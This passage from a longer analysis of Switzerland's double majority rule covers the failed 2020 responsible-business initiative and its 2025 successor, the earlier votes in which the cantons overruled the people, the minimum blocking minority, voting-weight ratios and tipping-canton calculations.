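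Golder and colleagues attribute the initiative's defeat in the cantons that rejected it to the strength of centre-right parties there. The party figures make this plausible, but a national sample of this size includes too few people from places like Uri and Glarus to test it canton by canton. Golder and colleagues also state that 8,508 more yes votes in the closest cantons would have secured a cantonal majority. According to the official results, 5,957 more in the same four small cantons would have been enough.

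### What took effect instead

Because the initiative failed, parliament's counter-proposal came into force in 2022. Large companies must report every year on human rights, the environment and corruption, and companies must check for child labour and for minerals from war zones. According to SwissCommunity, companies that fail to report or give false information risk fines of up to 100,000 francs. The law has no new liability rule, which was the part of the initiative that mattered most to the campaigners.

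Two business groups that opposed the initiative disagreed about who had defeated it. In *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative* (2020), the business federation economiesuisse credited the cantons with keeping Switzerland from a risky solo effort. The trades association, Schweizerischer Gewerbeverband, wrote in *sgv begrüsst das Nein zur Konzernverantwortungsinitiative* (2020) that the result showed the Swiss "sovereign" rejected experiments at such a time. In Swiss politics, "sovereign" usually means the voters, and most of them had just voted for the initiative. The statement is true only if the word means the people and the cantons together. That fairly describes who decides on amendments, but it reveals little about what most citizens wanted.

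Justice minister Karin Keller-Sutter, who had led the government's campaign for a no, said, "We voted differently, but we all want the same thing." She told the campaigners that the counter-proposal meant their efforts had achieved something.

The campaigners disagreed. Monika Roth, a co-chair of the initiative committee, said that companies policing themselves, without effective controls or liability, would not be enough. Marco Sassòli of the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ) called the popular majority a strong message that government and parliament must take into account in later laws, according to ICJ's *Switzerland* (2020). The popular majority had no legal force because the amendment had failed, but it gave the campaigners a reason to try again.

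### The second initiative

They launched a new initiative in January 2025 and submitted it that May. Like the first, it is a constitutional amendment that aims to make large companies liable for abuses and environmental damage by their foreign subsidiaries, but it would require more enforcement. According to Mondaq's *Swiss Federal Council announces counterproposal to new Responsible Business Initiative*, a public authority would check companies' reports, investigate violations and impose penalties based on a group's revenue, and the government would have to make it easier for claimants to bring cases in Switzerland.

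The Federal Council had wanted no counter-proposal to the first initiative, but this time it offered one itself. CMS's *Indirect Counterproposal to the Responsible Business Initiative* (2026) reports that the Council opposes the new initiative but on 2 April 2026 published a draft law modelled on the EU's rules and invited comments until 9 July. Unlike the law of 2022, the draft included a liability rule.

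The draft pleased few people. Economiesuisse rejected it on the day it appeared, arguing in *Federal Council puts Switzerland in a difficult position* (2026) that it went well beyond EU law. The FDP rejected it too. The Centre, formed from the CVP and a smaller party in 2021, supported it in principle but thought it went too far. According to Südostschweiz's *Gegenvorschlag zur Konzernverantwortung erhält kaum Zuspruch* (2026), the campaigners, the Social Democrats and the Green Liberals welcomed its direction, though the campaigners thought it did not yet go far enough. The government later reported that most responses had favoured a counter-proposal, but many who wanted one did not want this draft.

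On 25 November 2026 the Federal Council sent parliament a weaker version. Bundesrat's *Neues Gesetz für die nachhaltige Unternehmensführung* (2026) puts the number of companies with specific duties of care at about 30, and at most 60. Around 110 would have to publish sustainability reports, just over half as many as today. The federal authority that oversees auditors would supervise both duties.

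The bill's liability rules are much narrower than those in the 2020 initiative. A company would have to pay for harm it caused by culpably neglecting its duties, but the person harmed would have to prove this in court. In 2020 the campaigners wanted the company to have to prove that it had taken care. The company would not be liable for harm caused only by its business partners.

Parliament now has to decide how much to offer. If it passes a law strong enough to satisfy the campaigners, they may withdraw the initiative, and the cantons will have no veto. If it passes a weak law or none, the initiative will go to a vote in which 50.7% might again not be enough. Hagen (2026), in *Beat Jans krebst zurück*, calls this a difficult bet for parliament. Opponents of new liability can hope that the cantons will stop the initiative again, but if the cantons do not, the stricter rule will enter the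 constitution.

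## The nine earlier votes in which cantons overruled the people

Before the responsible-business vote of 2020, nine measures had won a majority of voters but failed to win a majority of cantons. Seven of them, or something close to them, won both majorities between seven months and 33 years later. One came back in a much narrower form, and one has not come back.

| Date | Subject | National yes share | Cantonal votes, yes to no | Similar measure accepted |
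|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 1866 | Weights and measures | 50.4% | 9.5 to 12.5 | 1874, after 8 years |
| 13 March 1955 | Protection of tenants and consumers | 50.2% | 7 to 15 | 1972 (tenants only), after 17 years |
| 15 November 1970 | Federal finances | 55.4% | 9 to 13 | 1971, after 7 months |
| 4 March 1973 | Education | 52.8% | 10.5 to 11.5 | 2006, after 33 years |
| 2 March 1975 | Economic policy | 52.8% | 11 to 11 | 1978, after 3 years |
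| 27 February 1983 | Energy | 50.9% | 11 to 12 | 1990, after 7 years |
| 12 June 1994 | Promotion of culture | 51.0% | 11 to 12 | 1999, after 5 years |
| 12 June 1994 | Easier naturalisation | 52.8% | 10 to 13 | 2017 (third generation only), after 23 years |
| 3 March 2013 | Family policy | 54.3% | 10 to 13 | none |

Until Jura became a canton there were 22 cantonal votes, so the first five measures in the table needed 11.5. The other four needed 12. Four of the nine (education, economic policy, energy and culture) fell short by one cantonal vote or less.

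### Litres and rents: 1866 and 1955

The earliest case concerned the metric system. The constitution of 1848 told the Confederation to unify weights and measures, but only on the basis of an existing agreement among nearly half of the cantons. That agreement mixed metric units with feet and pounds, and Parliament wanted to drop the reference to it so that a later law could introduce the metre and the kilogram. Opponents called the change expensive, useless and contrary to the will of the cantons. Bolliger recounts in *Wegen des Ständemehrs* (2010) that a Catholic conservative newspaper in Lucerne insisted people wanted to keep drinking a *Schoppen*, not half a litre.

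The amendment was one of nine on the ballot that day, and voters approved it by 159,182 to 156,396, according to the Chancellerie fédérale's *Poids et mesures*. Support differed widely between cantons, with 91.4% voting yes in Zurich and 1% in Appenzell Innerrhoden. The cantonal count of 9.5 to 12.5 is not quite comparable with later ones because eight cantons, as Bolliger notes, determined their cantonal vote by a separate procedure. Uri and Nidwalden called special open-air assemblies of citizens, and in Fribourg and Ticino the cantonal parliament decided.

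The delay did little harm to the metric system. An 1868 law allowed its use alongside the old units. The 1866 amendment stated that setting weights and measures is a federal matter, according to the text in Bundesblatt's *Bundesgesez betreffend die Revision der Bundesverfassung*. The constitution of 1874 contained the same sentence, and metric units became compulsory in 1877.

Nearly ninety years passed before the cantons overruled the voters again. Switzerland had controlled prices and rents during the Second World War, and parliament was gradually loosening the controls. The trade unions responded with an initiative "for the protection of tenants and consumers" and collected more than 200,000 signatures for it in five months. The initiative would have required landlords to get official permission, until 1960, to raise rents above the level of late 1953, and would have let the government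 relax the controls only where enough homes stood empty. It would also have allowed the government to set maximum prices in badly disturbed markets.

All the centre and right-wing parties opposed the initiative, as did the business associations and the homeowners. According to Bolliger (2010), in *Rückkehr zu mehr staatlicher Preis- und Mietzinskontrolle scheitert am Ständemehr*, they called it a return to the war economy and argued that rent limits would amount to expropriation because owners would eventually make losses. The initiative won 50.2% of the vote but only six full cantons and two half-cantons, or seven cantonal votes, the worst cantonal result in the table. Parliament's milder counter-proposal also failed, with 40.7% of the vote and 8.5 cantonal votes.

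According to Swissvotes, the authorities nevertheless took the result as a sign that people wanted price control to continue. In 1956 the voters and cantons accepted a limited extension, and further temporary provisions followed. A lasting article protecting tenants passed on 5 March 1972, with so little opposition that Graf (2010) titled his account *Unbestrittener Mieterschutz*, "undisputed tenant protection". It targeted abusive rents where housing was short and did not bring back general rent control. Protection for consumers came later, through an initiative against abusive prices that passed in 1982 and led to a permanent price supervisor.

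### Four defeats in twelve years: 1970 to 1983

In November 1970 the cantons rejected, by 13 to 9, an amendment that 55.4% of voters had approved. That is still the largest popular majority they have overruled. The Confederation may levy its income and sales taxes only under a constitutional authority that expires and has to be renewed. Parliament wanted the amendment to make that authority permanent, but critics valued the expiry date because it forces the government to come back to the voters.

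The federal government could not do without the money. In June 1971 a new version, which extended the taxes to 1982, won 72.7% of the vote and every canton. Voters have renewed the taxes ever since, most recently in 2018, with 84.1% in favour and again every canton. The 1970 veto therefore cost the Confederation no revenue, but it did block the permanent power to tax, which the Confederation still does not have.

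The education article of 1973 would have guaranteed a right to education suited to a person's abilities and made schooling a joint task of the Confederation and the cantons. Schools are among the oldest cantonal responsibilities, and opponents feared that federal officials would end up running them. The article fell one cantonal vote short. An article on funding scientific research passed easily the same day, so voters evidently accepted some federal role in learning.

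After that defeat, the cantons went on coordinating their schools mostly through agreements among themselves. In 1985 voters and cantons agreed on a common start to the school year, but a general settlement came only in May 2006, when new education articles won 85.6% of the vote and every canton. Unlike the 1973 text, the new articles leave the cantons in charge of schools, which had been the most controversial issue. The Confederation may step in only if the cantons fail to harmonise matters such as the age at which children start and the length and aims of each stage.

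On 2 March 1975 a constitutional measure failed because the cantons tied. One more half-canton in favour would have passed it. The measure would have given the Confederation broad powers to steer the economy through credit, public spending and foreign trade, if necessary by departing from the constitutional freedom of trade. Opponents disliked both the intervention in markets and the influence the federal government would have gained over cantonal budgets. A more cautious article passed in February 1978 with 68.4% of the popular vote and all 22 cantonal votes.

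After the oil crises of the 1970s, parliament proposed the energy article of 1983, which would have let the Confederation set principles for saving energy and promote new sources. The main opponents were the right and business, who thought the market and the cantons could manage energy without federal rules. The article won 50.9% of the popular vote but only 11 of the 23 cantonal votes, one short of a majority. Another energy article passed in September 1990 with 71.1% of the vote and in every canton. Both its different drafting and the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, which had changed how the Swiss thought about energy, contributed to the better result.

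### Culture, citizenship and families: 1994 and 2013

On 12 June 1994, two amendments won a majority of the popular vote but not of the cantons. One would have given the Confederation an explicit power to promote culture. The Confederation had been paying for films, museums and the arts for decades without a clear constitutional basis. Opponents saw culture as a matter for cantons, communes and private patrons. The article won 51.0% of the vote but failed by 11 cantonal votes to 12.

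Five years later the power entered the constitution anyway, as part of the complete revision of 1999. Article 69 makes culture a cantonal responsibility but allows the Confederation to support cultural activities of national interest. Nobody voted on this article separately, since it was one of almost 200 in the new text.

The other amendment of June 1994 would have made it easier for young foreigners who had grown up in Switzerland to become citizens. Cantons and communes had their own residence requirements and often slow procedures, which the amendment would have let the Confederation simplify for this group. The parties in government supported it, and smaller parties further to the right led the opposition. It won 52.8% of the vote, but the cantons rejected it by 13 to 10.

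After the 1994 defeat, Parliament tried again in 2004 with two amendments, one for the second generation of immigrant families and one that would have made the third generation Swiss at birth. The plan for the second generation was rejected (Bundesrat, 2004). Only about 43% of voters supported it, so it lacked even the popular majority of 1994. The plan for the third generation also failed. In February 2017, a milder version for the third generation, which simplified the application without making citizenship automatic, passed with 60.4% of the vote and 17 cantonal votes. The second generation, who were the subject of the 1994 vote, still have to use the ordinary procedure.

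The family article of 2013 would have required the Confederation and the cantons to help people combine work and family life. The cantons would have had to provide enough childcare places, and the Confederation could have set rules if they did not. The SVP led the opposition and argued that the state should not take over raising children. The FDP also opposed the article, mostly because of its cost and the loss of cantonal autonomy. The article won 54.3% of the vote, but the cantons rejected it by 13 to 10. *Vorstösse zur Abschwächung des klassischen Ständemehrs* (Bühlmann, Hirter and Schaub 2024) lists Zurich, Bern, Geneva and Vaud, four of the most populous cantons, on the losing side.

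No comparable article went to a vote between then and June 2026. Parliament has continued to subsidise new childcare places under a 2003 law, and voters approved a paternity leave law in 2020. Supporters of the 2013 article have therefore obtained some of what they wanted without the cantons' consent, but not the duty to provide childcare, which was the article's main point.

### Delay or defeat

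The cantons mostly delayed action rather than preventing it, since most of the subjects later returned. The wait was typically three to eight years, but much longer for education. The later measure was rarely the one voters had first approved, and only the sentence on weights and measures returned unchanged. The tax power of 1971 was temporary, the economic article of 1978 gave the Confederation less room to intervene, and the education articles of 2006 left the cantons in charge.

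The second attempts also won much wider support. The new versions on taxes, economic policy, energy and education carried every canton, after the first attempts had won between 50.9% and 55.4% of the national vote. This is good evidence that drafters of a failed amendment can often find a version its opponents accept. It is weaker evidence that the country was better off for having waited, since the first majorities got less than they had voted for, and a generation of pupils finished school before the education amendment passed.

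The record of the nine votes is probably too encouraging a guide to what happens after a popular initiative fails in the cantons. Eight of the nine were on amendments that parliament had passed, and the government had the staff, the time and the continuing need to draft another. People who have to start again by collecting signatures are in a weaker position. Only the unions' initiative of 1955 came from citizens. Its supporters had to rely on the authorities to interpret their 50.2% of the vote generously, and a lasting article took 17 years.

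Approval by the Council of States, whose members the cantons elect, does not guarantee a majority of the cantons. Parliament wrote the other eight measures, so each had passed the Council of States before voters in most cantons rejected it.

### How rare these cases are

Since 1848 the Swiss have voted on well over 400 measures that needed both majorities, and the cantons overruled a popular majority in ten of them, or about 2%. That figure understates the effect of the cantonal majority rule, because most of the other measures that failed had no popular majority to overrule. Of the measures that won a popular majority, the cantons stopped roughly one in twenty. The share has been higher recently, with the cantons stopping two of the 24 measures that voters approved between January 2010 and February 2025.

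Eight of the ten cases have occurred since 1970. One occurred in the nineteenth century, none in the first half of the twentieth, and four between November 1970 and February 1983. This is partly because the Swiss vote more often. They held nearly twice as many national votes between 1970 and 2020 as in the previous 122 years. But the number of overruled majorities rose from two to eight, which is more than the additional votes alone would explain. Chance may account for some of the rest, since there are so few cases and two of the eight fell on a single day.

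A narrow popular majority does not usually lead to a veto. The initiative to limit second homes passed in 2012 with 50.6% of the vote and 13.5 cantonal votes, and the initiative against mass immigration passed in 2014 with 50.3% and 14.5. The family article of 2013 won a larger share of the national vote, 54.3%, but failed with only ten cantonal votes. In 2009 a temporary rise in value-added tax to finance disability insurance won 54.6% and passed by 12 cantonal votes to 11. The distribution of yes votes across the cantons can therefore matter more than several percentage points in the national result.

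The European Economic Area treaty of 1992 is not on the list, because most voters rejected it too.

The results from 2021 to June 2026 contain no eleventh case, and neither do those of 29 November 2026. Several amendments passed with moderate popular majorities and a comfortable lead in the cantons. A ban on tobacco advertising aimed at children won 56.6% of the vote in 2022, and a thirteenth monthly payment of the state pension won 58.2% in 2024, each with 15 cantonal votes. The SVP's initiative to keep the population below ten million received 45.2% of the vote on 14 June 2026, according to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026). The cantons also rejected it, according to SRF's *Initiative «Keine 10-Mio-Schweiz» gescheitert*.

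In November 2026, three measures needed both majorities, and voters and cantons agreed on all of them. Journal21's *Bundesrat und Parlament* (2026) reports that a rise in value-added tax to pay for the thirteenth pension payment failed, with 55.2% of voters and 21.5 cantonal votes against it. A ban on fireworks passed with 59.8% of the vote and won every canton. The third measure, an initiative on the taxation of married couples, won neither majority. It was the successor to one of the few proposals that had won a majority of cantons but lost the popular vote.

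### When the cantons said yes and the people said no

Such reverse cases have occurred four times, in 1910, 1957, 2002 and 2016. They attract less attention than the overruled majorities because the requirement of a cantonal majority did not change any of the four outcomes. A measure that most voters reject would also fail under ordinary majority rule.

On 23 October 1910 the Swiss voted on proportional representation. The FDP dominated the National Council under a system in which the strongest party in a constituency could take all its seats, and Catholic conservatives and Social Democrats joined forces to change it. Their initiative won the cantonal vote by 12 to 10 but only 47.5% of the popular vote. Another initiative passed in 1918 with 66.8%, and the FDP lost its majority at the 1919 election.

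In March 1957 an article on civil defence won 14 cantonal votes to 8 but only 48.1% of the popular vote. It would have obliged women to serve, at a time when they could not vote in federal matters. In protest, the commune of Unterbäch in Valais let women cast ballots that day, but the authorities did not count them. A new version without compulsory service for women passed in 1959, with 62.3% of the popular vote and a majority in every canton.

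The SVP's asylum initiative of 24 November 2002 was much closer. It would have required Switzerland to turn away almost all asylum seekers who arrived through a safe country. The cantons accepted it by 12.5 to 10.5, but it failed in the popular vote by about 4,200 votes out of more than 2.2 million. Parliament later tightened asylum rules by ordinary law, which doesn't require a majority of cantons, and 67.8% of voters approved the main revision in 2006.

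The vote of 28 February 2016 is the only one that a court later annulled. The CVP's initiative sought to abolish the "marriage penalty", the higher federal income tax that some married couples pay compared with unmarried couples on the same incomes. It also defined marriage as a union between a man and a woman, which lost it support. The initiative won 16.5 cantonal votes to 6.5, a larger lead than many successful amendments achieve, but only 49.2% of the popular vote.

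Before the vote, the Federal Council had told citizens that the penalty affected about 80,000 married couples with two incomes. In 2018 it admitted that the number was about 454,000. The Federal Supreme Court annulled the result in April 2019, the first time it had annulled a national vote. It judged that the error was serious and the margin so small that correct figures might have changed the outcome. A different outcome was more realistic than the national percentage alone suggests, because the cantons had already said yes by a wide margin. The initiative needed only the popular majority, and it would have won that if fewer than 30,000 people had switched from no to yes.

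The CVP withdrew the initiative in 2020, so there was no second vote on the same text, and the debate moved to other ways of removing the penalty. In March 2026 voters approved a law to tax spouses separately. GLP's *Parolenspiegel* (2026), the Green Liberal Party's record of its voting recommendations, lists the result.

The Centre, the CVP's successor, preferred its own solution and kept its new initiative on the ballot. Under it, couples would have paid tax jointly or separately, whichever was cheaper for them. On 29 November 2026, as Journal21 reports, 58.9% of voters rejected it, and so did cantons with 20.5 of the 23 cantonal votes. Ten years earlier, an initiative with the same purpose had won 16.5 cantonal votes.

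## How small a minority can block and how large a majority is needed

In 1970, 44.6% of voters opposed the federal finance amendment, and it failed because it did not win a majority of cantons. No smaller minority has defeated an amendment through the cantonal majority rule. In theory, about 9% of voters could block one.

The 9% is the smallest no vote that could, in theory, produce a cantonal veto, and it would be enough only if the opponents lived in exactly the right places. Campaigners need to know the yes share of the national vote at which a majority of the cantons usually votes yes too. That share depends on how opinion on the subject varies from canton to canton.

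### The smallest possible blocking minority

An amendment fails if cantons with 11.5 of the 23 cantonal votes reject it. To find the fewest voters who could bring that about:

1. Divide the number of voters in each canton by its cantonal votes, so that a half-canton's voters count double.
2. Starting with the lowest result, add cantons until they hold 11.5 votes.
3. Take just over half of the voters in those cantons, and assume that everyone else in the country says yes.
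4. Divide by the number of voters in the whole country.

Bundesrat (2026), the Federal Council's decree on the votes of 28 September 2025, puts the national electorate at 5,641,294. The cheapest 11.5 cantonal votes are these:

| Canton | Eligible voters | Cantonal votes | Voters per cantonal vote | Running total of cantonal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzell Innerrhoden | 12,385 | 0.5 | 24,770 | 0.5 |
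| Glarus | 26,836 | 1 | 26,836 | 1.5 |
| Uri | 27,226 | 1 | 27,226 | 2.5 |
| Schaffhausen | 54,628 | 1 | 54,628 | 3.5 |
| Jura | 54,885 | 1 | 54,885 | 4.5 |
| Obwalden | 27,787 | 0.5 | 55,574 | 5 |
| Nidwalden | 32,118 | 0.5 | 64,236 | 5.5 |
| Appenzell Ausserrhoden | 39,526 | 0.5 | 79,052 | 6 |
| Zug | 79,496 | 1 | 79,496 | 7 |
| Schwyz | 109,052 | 1 | 109,052 | 8 |
| Neuchâtel | 115,110 | 1 | 115,110 | 9 |
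| Graubünden | 142,771 | 1 | 142,771 | 10 |
| Thurgau | 182,141 | 1 | 182,141 | 11 |
| Basel-Stadt | 114,378 | 0.5 | 228,756 | 11.5 |

The last row departs from the strict order. Solothurn comes next after Thurgau, but its full vote would take the total to 12, and the opponents need only another half vote. The last row is therefore Basel-Stadt, which has a half vote and 114,378 voters, compared with Solothurn's 184,066.

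The 14 cantons together have 1,018,339 voters. Just over half of that is about 509,000 people, or 9.0% of the Swiss electorate. With Solothurn in place of Basel-Stadt, the share is 9.6%.

This agrees with the figure of about 9% that people usually credit to the Swiss political scientist Wolf Linder. Members of parliament were already using that figure in 1993. The blocking minority had shrunk since 1848 as the populous cantons grew faster than the others, but it has hardly changed in the last three decades. The same calculation for the electorate of November 2020 gives 9.1%.

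These percentages assume that everyone votes. Only about half of the electorate does, so far fewer people are needed to block an amendment. At the turnout of the September 2025 vote on a property tax amendment, about 253,000 no votes could have blocked the amendment, even if all other voters had supported it. That is 9.2% of the valid ballots and 4.5% of those entitled to vote.

A minority of about the same size could also win a cantonal majority for an amendment. This takes 12 cantonal votes instead of 11.5, which brings in Solothurn but leaves the minimum at 9.6%. The amendment would still fail for lack of a popular majority, so a small, well-placed minority can block a change to the constitution but cannot make one.

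### Why nobody has come near 9%

To block with 9%, the opponents would have to win each of the 14 cantons by a handful of votes and get no support anywhere else. Real opposition is never spread like that, because people in Zurich and Bern who share the views of people in Schwyz also vote no. Their votes raise the national no share without helping the veto.

The 14 cantons also disagree with one another. They include Catholic valleys in the centre of the country, two French-speaking cantons in the Jura hills and the city of Basel. In the 2020 vote on responsible business, support among them ranged from 31.6% in Schwyz to 68.7% in Jura. Eleven of the 14 rejected the initiative, while Jura, Neuchâtel and Basel-Stadt accepted it. In the property tax vote of September 2025, the same eleven voted yes and the other three voted no.

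Those eleven cantons hold nine votes, 2.5 short of a veto, so even when they vote together they need larger cantons to join them. In 2020 Aargau, St Gallen, Lucerne, Valais, Solothurn and Basel-Landschaft did. Lucerne is their most reliable ally. Schuler found it on the winning side almost every time the cantonal majority decided a vote. Lucerne has 288,363 voters, more than the eight smallest cantons in the table combined.

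Far fewer opponents could have blocked the 2020 initiative. Aargau, St Gallen and Lucerne were not needed, because the other cantons that rejected it held 11.5 votes, enough to defeat it. About 350,000 people voted no in those other cantons, 13.7% of everyone who cast a valid vote. If all the remaining no voters in Switzerland had voted yes instead, the initiative would have won 86.3% of the national vote and still failed.

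That is hard to imagine, though. An argument that persuaded 900,000 opponents in the rest of the country would also persuade some in Uri and Thurgau, so the veto would fail long before the national yes share reached 86%. The theoretical minimum is useful for comparing rules or checking how far a design could go wrong, but it is nearly worthless as a forecast of Swiss votes.

### How much one vote weighs

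Zurich has 976,490 voters and one cantonal vote. Appenzell Innerrhoden has 12,385 voters and half a vote, equivalent to 24,770 voters for a whole one. One voter in Appenzell Innerrhoden therefore has as much weight in the cantonal count as 39 in Zurich (976,490 / 24,770 = 39.4). Treating the half vote as a whole one would wrongly give 79.

The ratio was about 11 to 1 in 1848. Bühlmann and colleagues record that it had reached 39 to 1 by 1994. It has stayed there because the two electorates have lately grown at the same pace, by about 2.5% each between 2020 and 2025.

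Voters in Appenzell Innerrhoden have the most weight and those in Zurich the least. Glarus and Uri are nearly as favoured as Appenzell Innerrhoden, and a voter in either has about 36 times the weight of one in Zurich. The national average is about 245,000 voters per cantonal vote, close to the figures for Valais and Ticino. Basel-Landschaft has fewer voters than Fribourg, but because it has only half a vote, it is the fifth most under-represented canton, after Zurich, Bern, Vaud and Aargau. A voter in Uri has 14 times the weight of one in Basel-Landschaft.

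Turnout changes the ratio too. In November 2020, 50.0% of the electorate voted in Zurich and 41.6% in Appenzell Innerrhoden, according to the Bundesrat's decree on the results. When valid ballots are counted instead of eligible voters, one ballot in Appenzell Innerrhoden weighed as much as 48 in Zurich.

All these ratios concern the cantonal count only. In the popular count every ballot weighs the same.

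### Weight and power

The British scientist Lionel Penrose in the 1940s and the American lawyer John Banzhaf in the 1960s defined a vote's power as the probability that it is decisive, meaning that changing it would flip the outcome, if all the other votes were cast at random. A vote's weight does not measure this probability.

Applying Banzhaf's version to the cantons requires only counting. For any one canton, the other 25 can vote yes or no in 33,554,432 combinations. A full canton's vote decides the result in 5,777,824 of them, or 17.2%, and a half-canton's vote does so in 2,855,320, or 8.5%. Half a vote therefore carries almost exactly half the power, which is not true in every weighted voting system.

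Penrose's version covers the voters inside each canton. If every voter tosses a fair coin, the chance that one ballot breaks a tie falls with the square root of the number of voters. Zurich has 79 times as many voters as Appenzell Innerrhoden, and the square root of 79 is about 8.9. Appenzell Innerrhoden has only half a cantonal vote, which reduces the ratio to 4.4. By this measure, a voter there has about four times as much power over the cantonal result as a voter in Zurich, rather than 39 times.

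The smaller number depends entirely on the assumption that each voter tosses a coin. Nearly a million coin tosses would put Zurich's yes share between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95 times in 100, but real results vary far more. Suppose instead that a canton's yes share could land almost anywhere within a range of, for example, 20 points, and that this range is the same for large and small cantons. Then the chance of an exact tie is inversely proportional to the number of voters, and the ratio goes back to 39. This is much closer to how the Swiss vote, so the simple ratio is the better guide.

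### The tipping canton

How much support a campaign needs depends on the tipping canton, not on the blocking minority or the weight of a vote. The tipping canton is the one that brings the total to at least 12 when cantonal votes are added up from the canton with the highest yes share to the one with the lowest. The amendment wins a cantonal majority if this canton votes yes and fails if it doesn't.

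The relevant gap is the national yes share minus the tipping canton's yes share. The cantons overrule a popular majority when the national share is above 50% and the tipping canton's share is not.

In the 2020 responsible-business vote, the nine cantons that accepted the initiative, from Jura down to Zurich, had 8.5 votes. Basel-Landschaft, with the next-highest yes share, would have brought the total to 9, Schaffhausen to 10, Glarus to 11 and Graubünden to 12. The Bundesamt für Statistik, the federal statistics office, records a yes share of 45.7% in Graubünden, five percentage points below the national 50.7%.

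If support rises by the same amount in every canton, a proposal needs 50% of the national vote plus the gap, or about 55% for this initiative.

The same calculation works for any vote with results by canton. Here it is for both initiatives of November 2020 and both measures of September 2025:

| Vote | National yes share | Tipping canton | Yes share there | Gap in points | National share needed for a cantonal majority |
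|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible business, 2020 | 50.7% | Graubünden | 45.7% | 5.0 | 55.0% |
| Ban on financing arms makers, 2020 | 42.5% | Solothurn | 36.9% | 5.6 | 55.6% |
| Electronic identity law, 2025 | 50.4% | Neuchâtel | 47.5% | 2.9 | 52.9% |
| Taxes on second homes, 2025 | 57.7% | Solothurn | 62.2% | −4.5 | 45.5% |

The electronic identity law was an ordinary statute, so it needed only a popular majority, and it passed by 21,224 votes. If it had also needed a majority of the cantons, it would have failed by 7.5 cantonal votes to 15.5. The responsible-business initiative had a slightly larger popular majority and lost less heavily among the cantons. The cantonal result on the electronic identity law attracted no attention because nobody had to count it.

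The amendment allowing cantons to levy a special property tax on second homes had a negative gap. It would have won a majority of the cantons with about 45.5% of the national vote, so the popular majority was harder to get than the cantonal one. The opposition was concentrated in Basel-Stadt and the six cantons where most people speak French. Opponents won Geneva and Vaud by very large margins, but this earned them only two cantonal votes.

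The share of the popular vote a proposal needs to win a cantonal majority therefore depends on where its supporters and opponents live. The share is higher for proposals that do best in large cities and in the French-speaking west, and the rule can be no obstacle at all for proposals whose opponents live there.

Adding the gap to 50% gives only an approximation, because support never rises by the same amount everywhere. A campaign that concentrates on Graubünden, Glarus and Schaffhausen may win a majority of cantons with a smaller share of the national vote than estimated, and one that wins over more people in Geneva may need a larger share.

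### How large a majority is usually enough

Defenders of the cantonal majority argued in the 1990s that people and cantons could realistically disagree only when the popular majority lay between 50% and 55%. The ten overruled majorities fit this well. The largest was 55.4%, and every amendment with more support has also won a majority of the cantons.

Within that range, it is hard to predict the cantonal result from the national vote. United Nations membership in 2002 and the value-added tax rise of 2009 each won 54.6% of the vote and only a narrow majority of the cantons. The Schengen and Dublin agreements of 2005 won the same share of the vote, but would have failed if they had needed the cantons' approval, according to a study by the research firm Sotomo described in *59-Prozent-Schock für die Euroturbos* (Rafi, 2026).

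Economiesuisse commissioned that study to find out how much support Bilaterals III would need if parliament required both majorities, and the answer was 59%. The political geographer Michael Hermann and his team at Sotomo compared the cantonal and national results of the main Swiss votes on Europe since 1992, including the 2005 extension of free movement, the 2014 and 2020 initiatives against immigration, and the June 2026 vote on a ten-million population limit. They then calculated the national yes share needed for a majority of the cantons to vote yes.

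If the package needs 59% of the vote, the gap is nine points, nearly twice the one in 2020, and 41% of voters could block it. Votes on Europe have divided the cantons unusually deeply, so a gap wider than five points is plausible.

At the end of October, Schäfer (2026), in *Bilaterale III*, reported new calculations under which the package would need close to 58%, and Kleinschmidt (2026), in *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III*, gave the same figure. At the turnout of September 2025, the difference between 58% and 59% is about 27,000 voters, far less than the uncertainty in either number.

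That uncertainty has several causes. There have been only a dozen or so important votes on Europe in more than thirty years, and some were about immigration rather than treaties. The pro-European vote on the anti-immigration initiatives was no, so one has to assume that people who voted no then would vote yes to a treaty now. Cantons also change, and many of the people whose votes produced the gap in the 1992 vote on the European Economic Area have since died.

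Rafi notes that the Sotomo figure is a statistical extrapolation, not a forecast. It estimates the level of popular support at which the cantonal majority would probably tip if support followed the old pattern, not how many people will support the package. At exactly 59% the result in the cantons would still be open, so a campaign that wanted to be safe would have to aim higher. Economiesuisse has given the study only to its board and management, so outside researchers cannot yet check the margin of error.

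## Whom the veto has protected

The cantonal majority has mainly protected voters in conservative, German-speaking cantons from changes they did not want. Many of these cantons are also small, rural and historically Catholic, so people have credited the rule with protecting each of those groups. The ten overruled majorities allow a rough test of these explanations, because some small cantons are not conservative and some Catholic ones are not German-speaking.

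### The record, canton by canton

In *Föderalismus contra Demokratie*, the University of Bern political scientists Sager and Vatter (2013) counted how often cantons had been on the winning side, meaning they voted no, in the nine overruled majorities up to then. The table adds the 2020 result.

| Cantons | Cantonal votes together | Wins in ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| Schwyz, Aargau, Appenzell Innerrhoden, Appenzell Ausserrhoden | 3 | 10 |
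| Lucerne, Uri, Schaffhausen, Obwalden, Nidwalden | 4 | 9 |
| Glarus, Zug, St Gallen, Valais | 4 | 8 |
| Bern, Geneva, Basel-Landschaft | 2.5 | 2 |
| Ticino, Neuchâtel, Basel-Stadt | 2.5 | 1 |
| Zurich | 1 | 0 |
| Jura | 1 | 0 of 5 |

The other five cantons (Vaud, Fribourg, Solothurn, Graubünden and Thurgau) have more mixed records.

The 13 cantons in the first three rows hold 11 cantonal votes, half a vote short of a veto. Before Jura became a canton, a tie at 11 was enough to block an amendment, so these cantons could have stopped any amendment on their own. In 2020 they cast 30% of the valid ballots. The legal scholar Hans-Urs Wili described a "curious veto belt" running from the western border across the Alps to the eastern one (cited in Vatter, *Föderalismus*, 2014).

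Part of this pattern comes from counting only votes in which the cantons overruled the people. When most voters say yes and most cantons say no, the cantons that said yes are usually the populous ones, so it is not surprising that Zurich always lost. Which small cantons won is more informative.

Schaffhausen and Jura each have about 55,000 voters and one cantonal vote. Schaffhausen won nine of the ten votes, and Jura has lost every time. Aargau has the fourth-largest electorate in the country, so its voters have less weight in the cantonal count than almost anyone else's, but the majority there got the result it wanted in all ten votes. A small canton gains from the rule only if enough other cantons share its voters' opinions.

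### Catholics and the cantons of 1848

The founders adopted the rule to protect the defeated Catholic cantons, and Sager and Vatter conclude that it still does. It has protected most of the old Sonderbund, but religion no longer explains which cantons win. Protestant and Catholic Appenzell have both won all ten votes, while Ticino and Jura, which are both Catholic, have won once between them.

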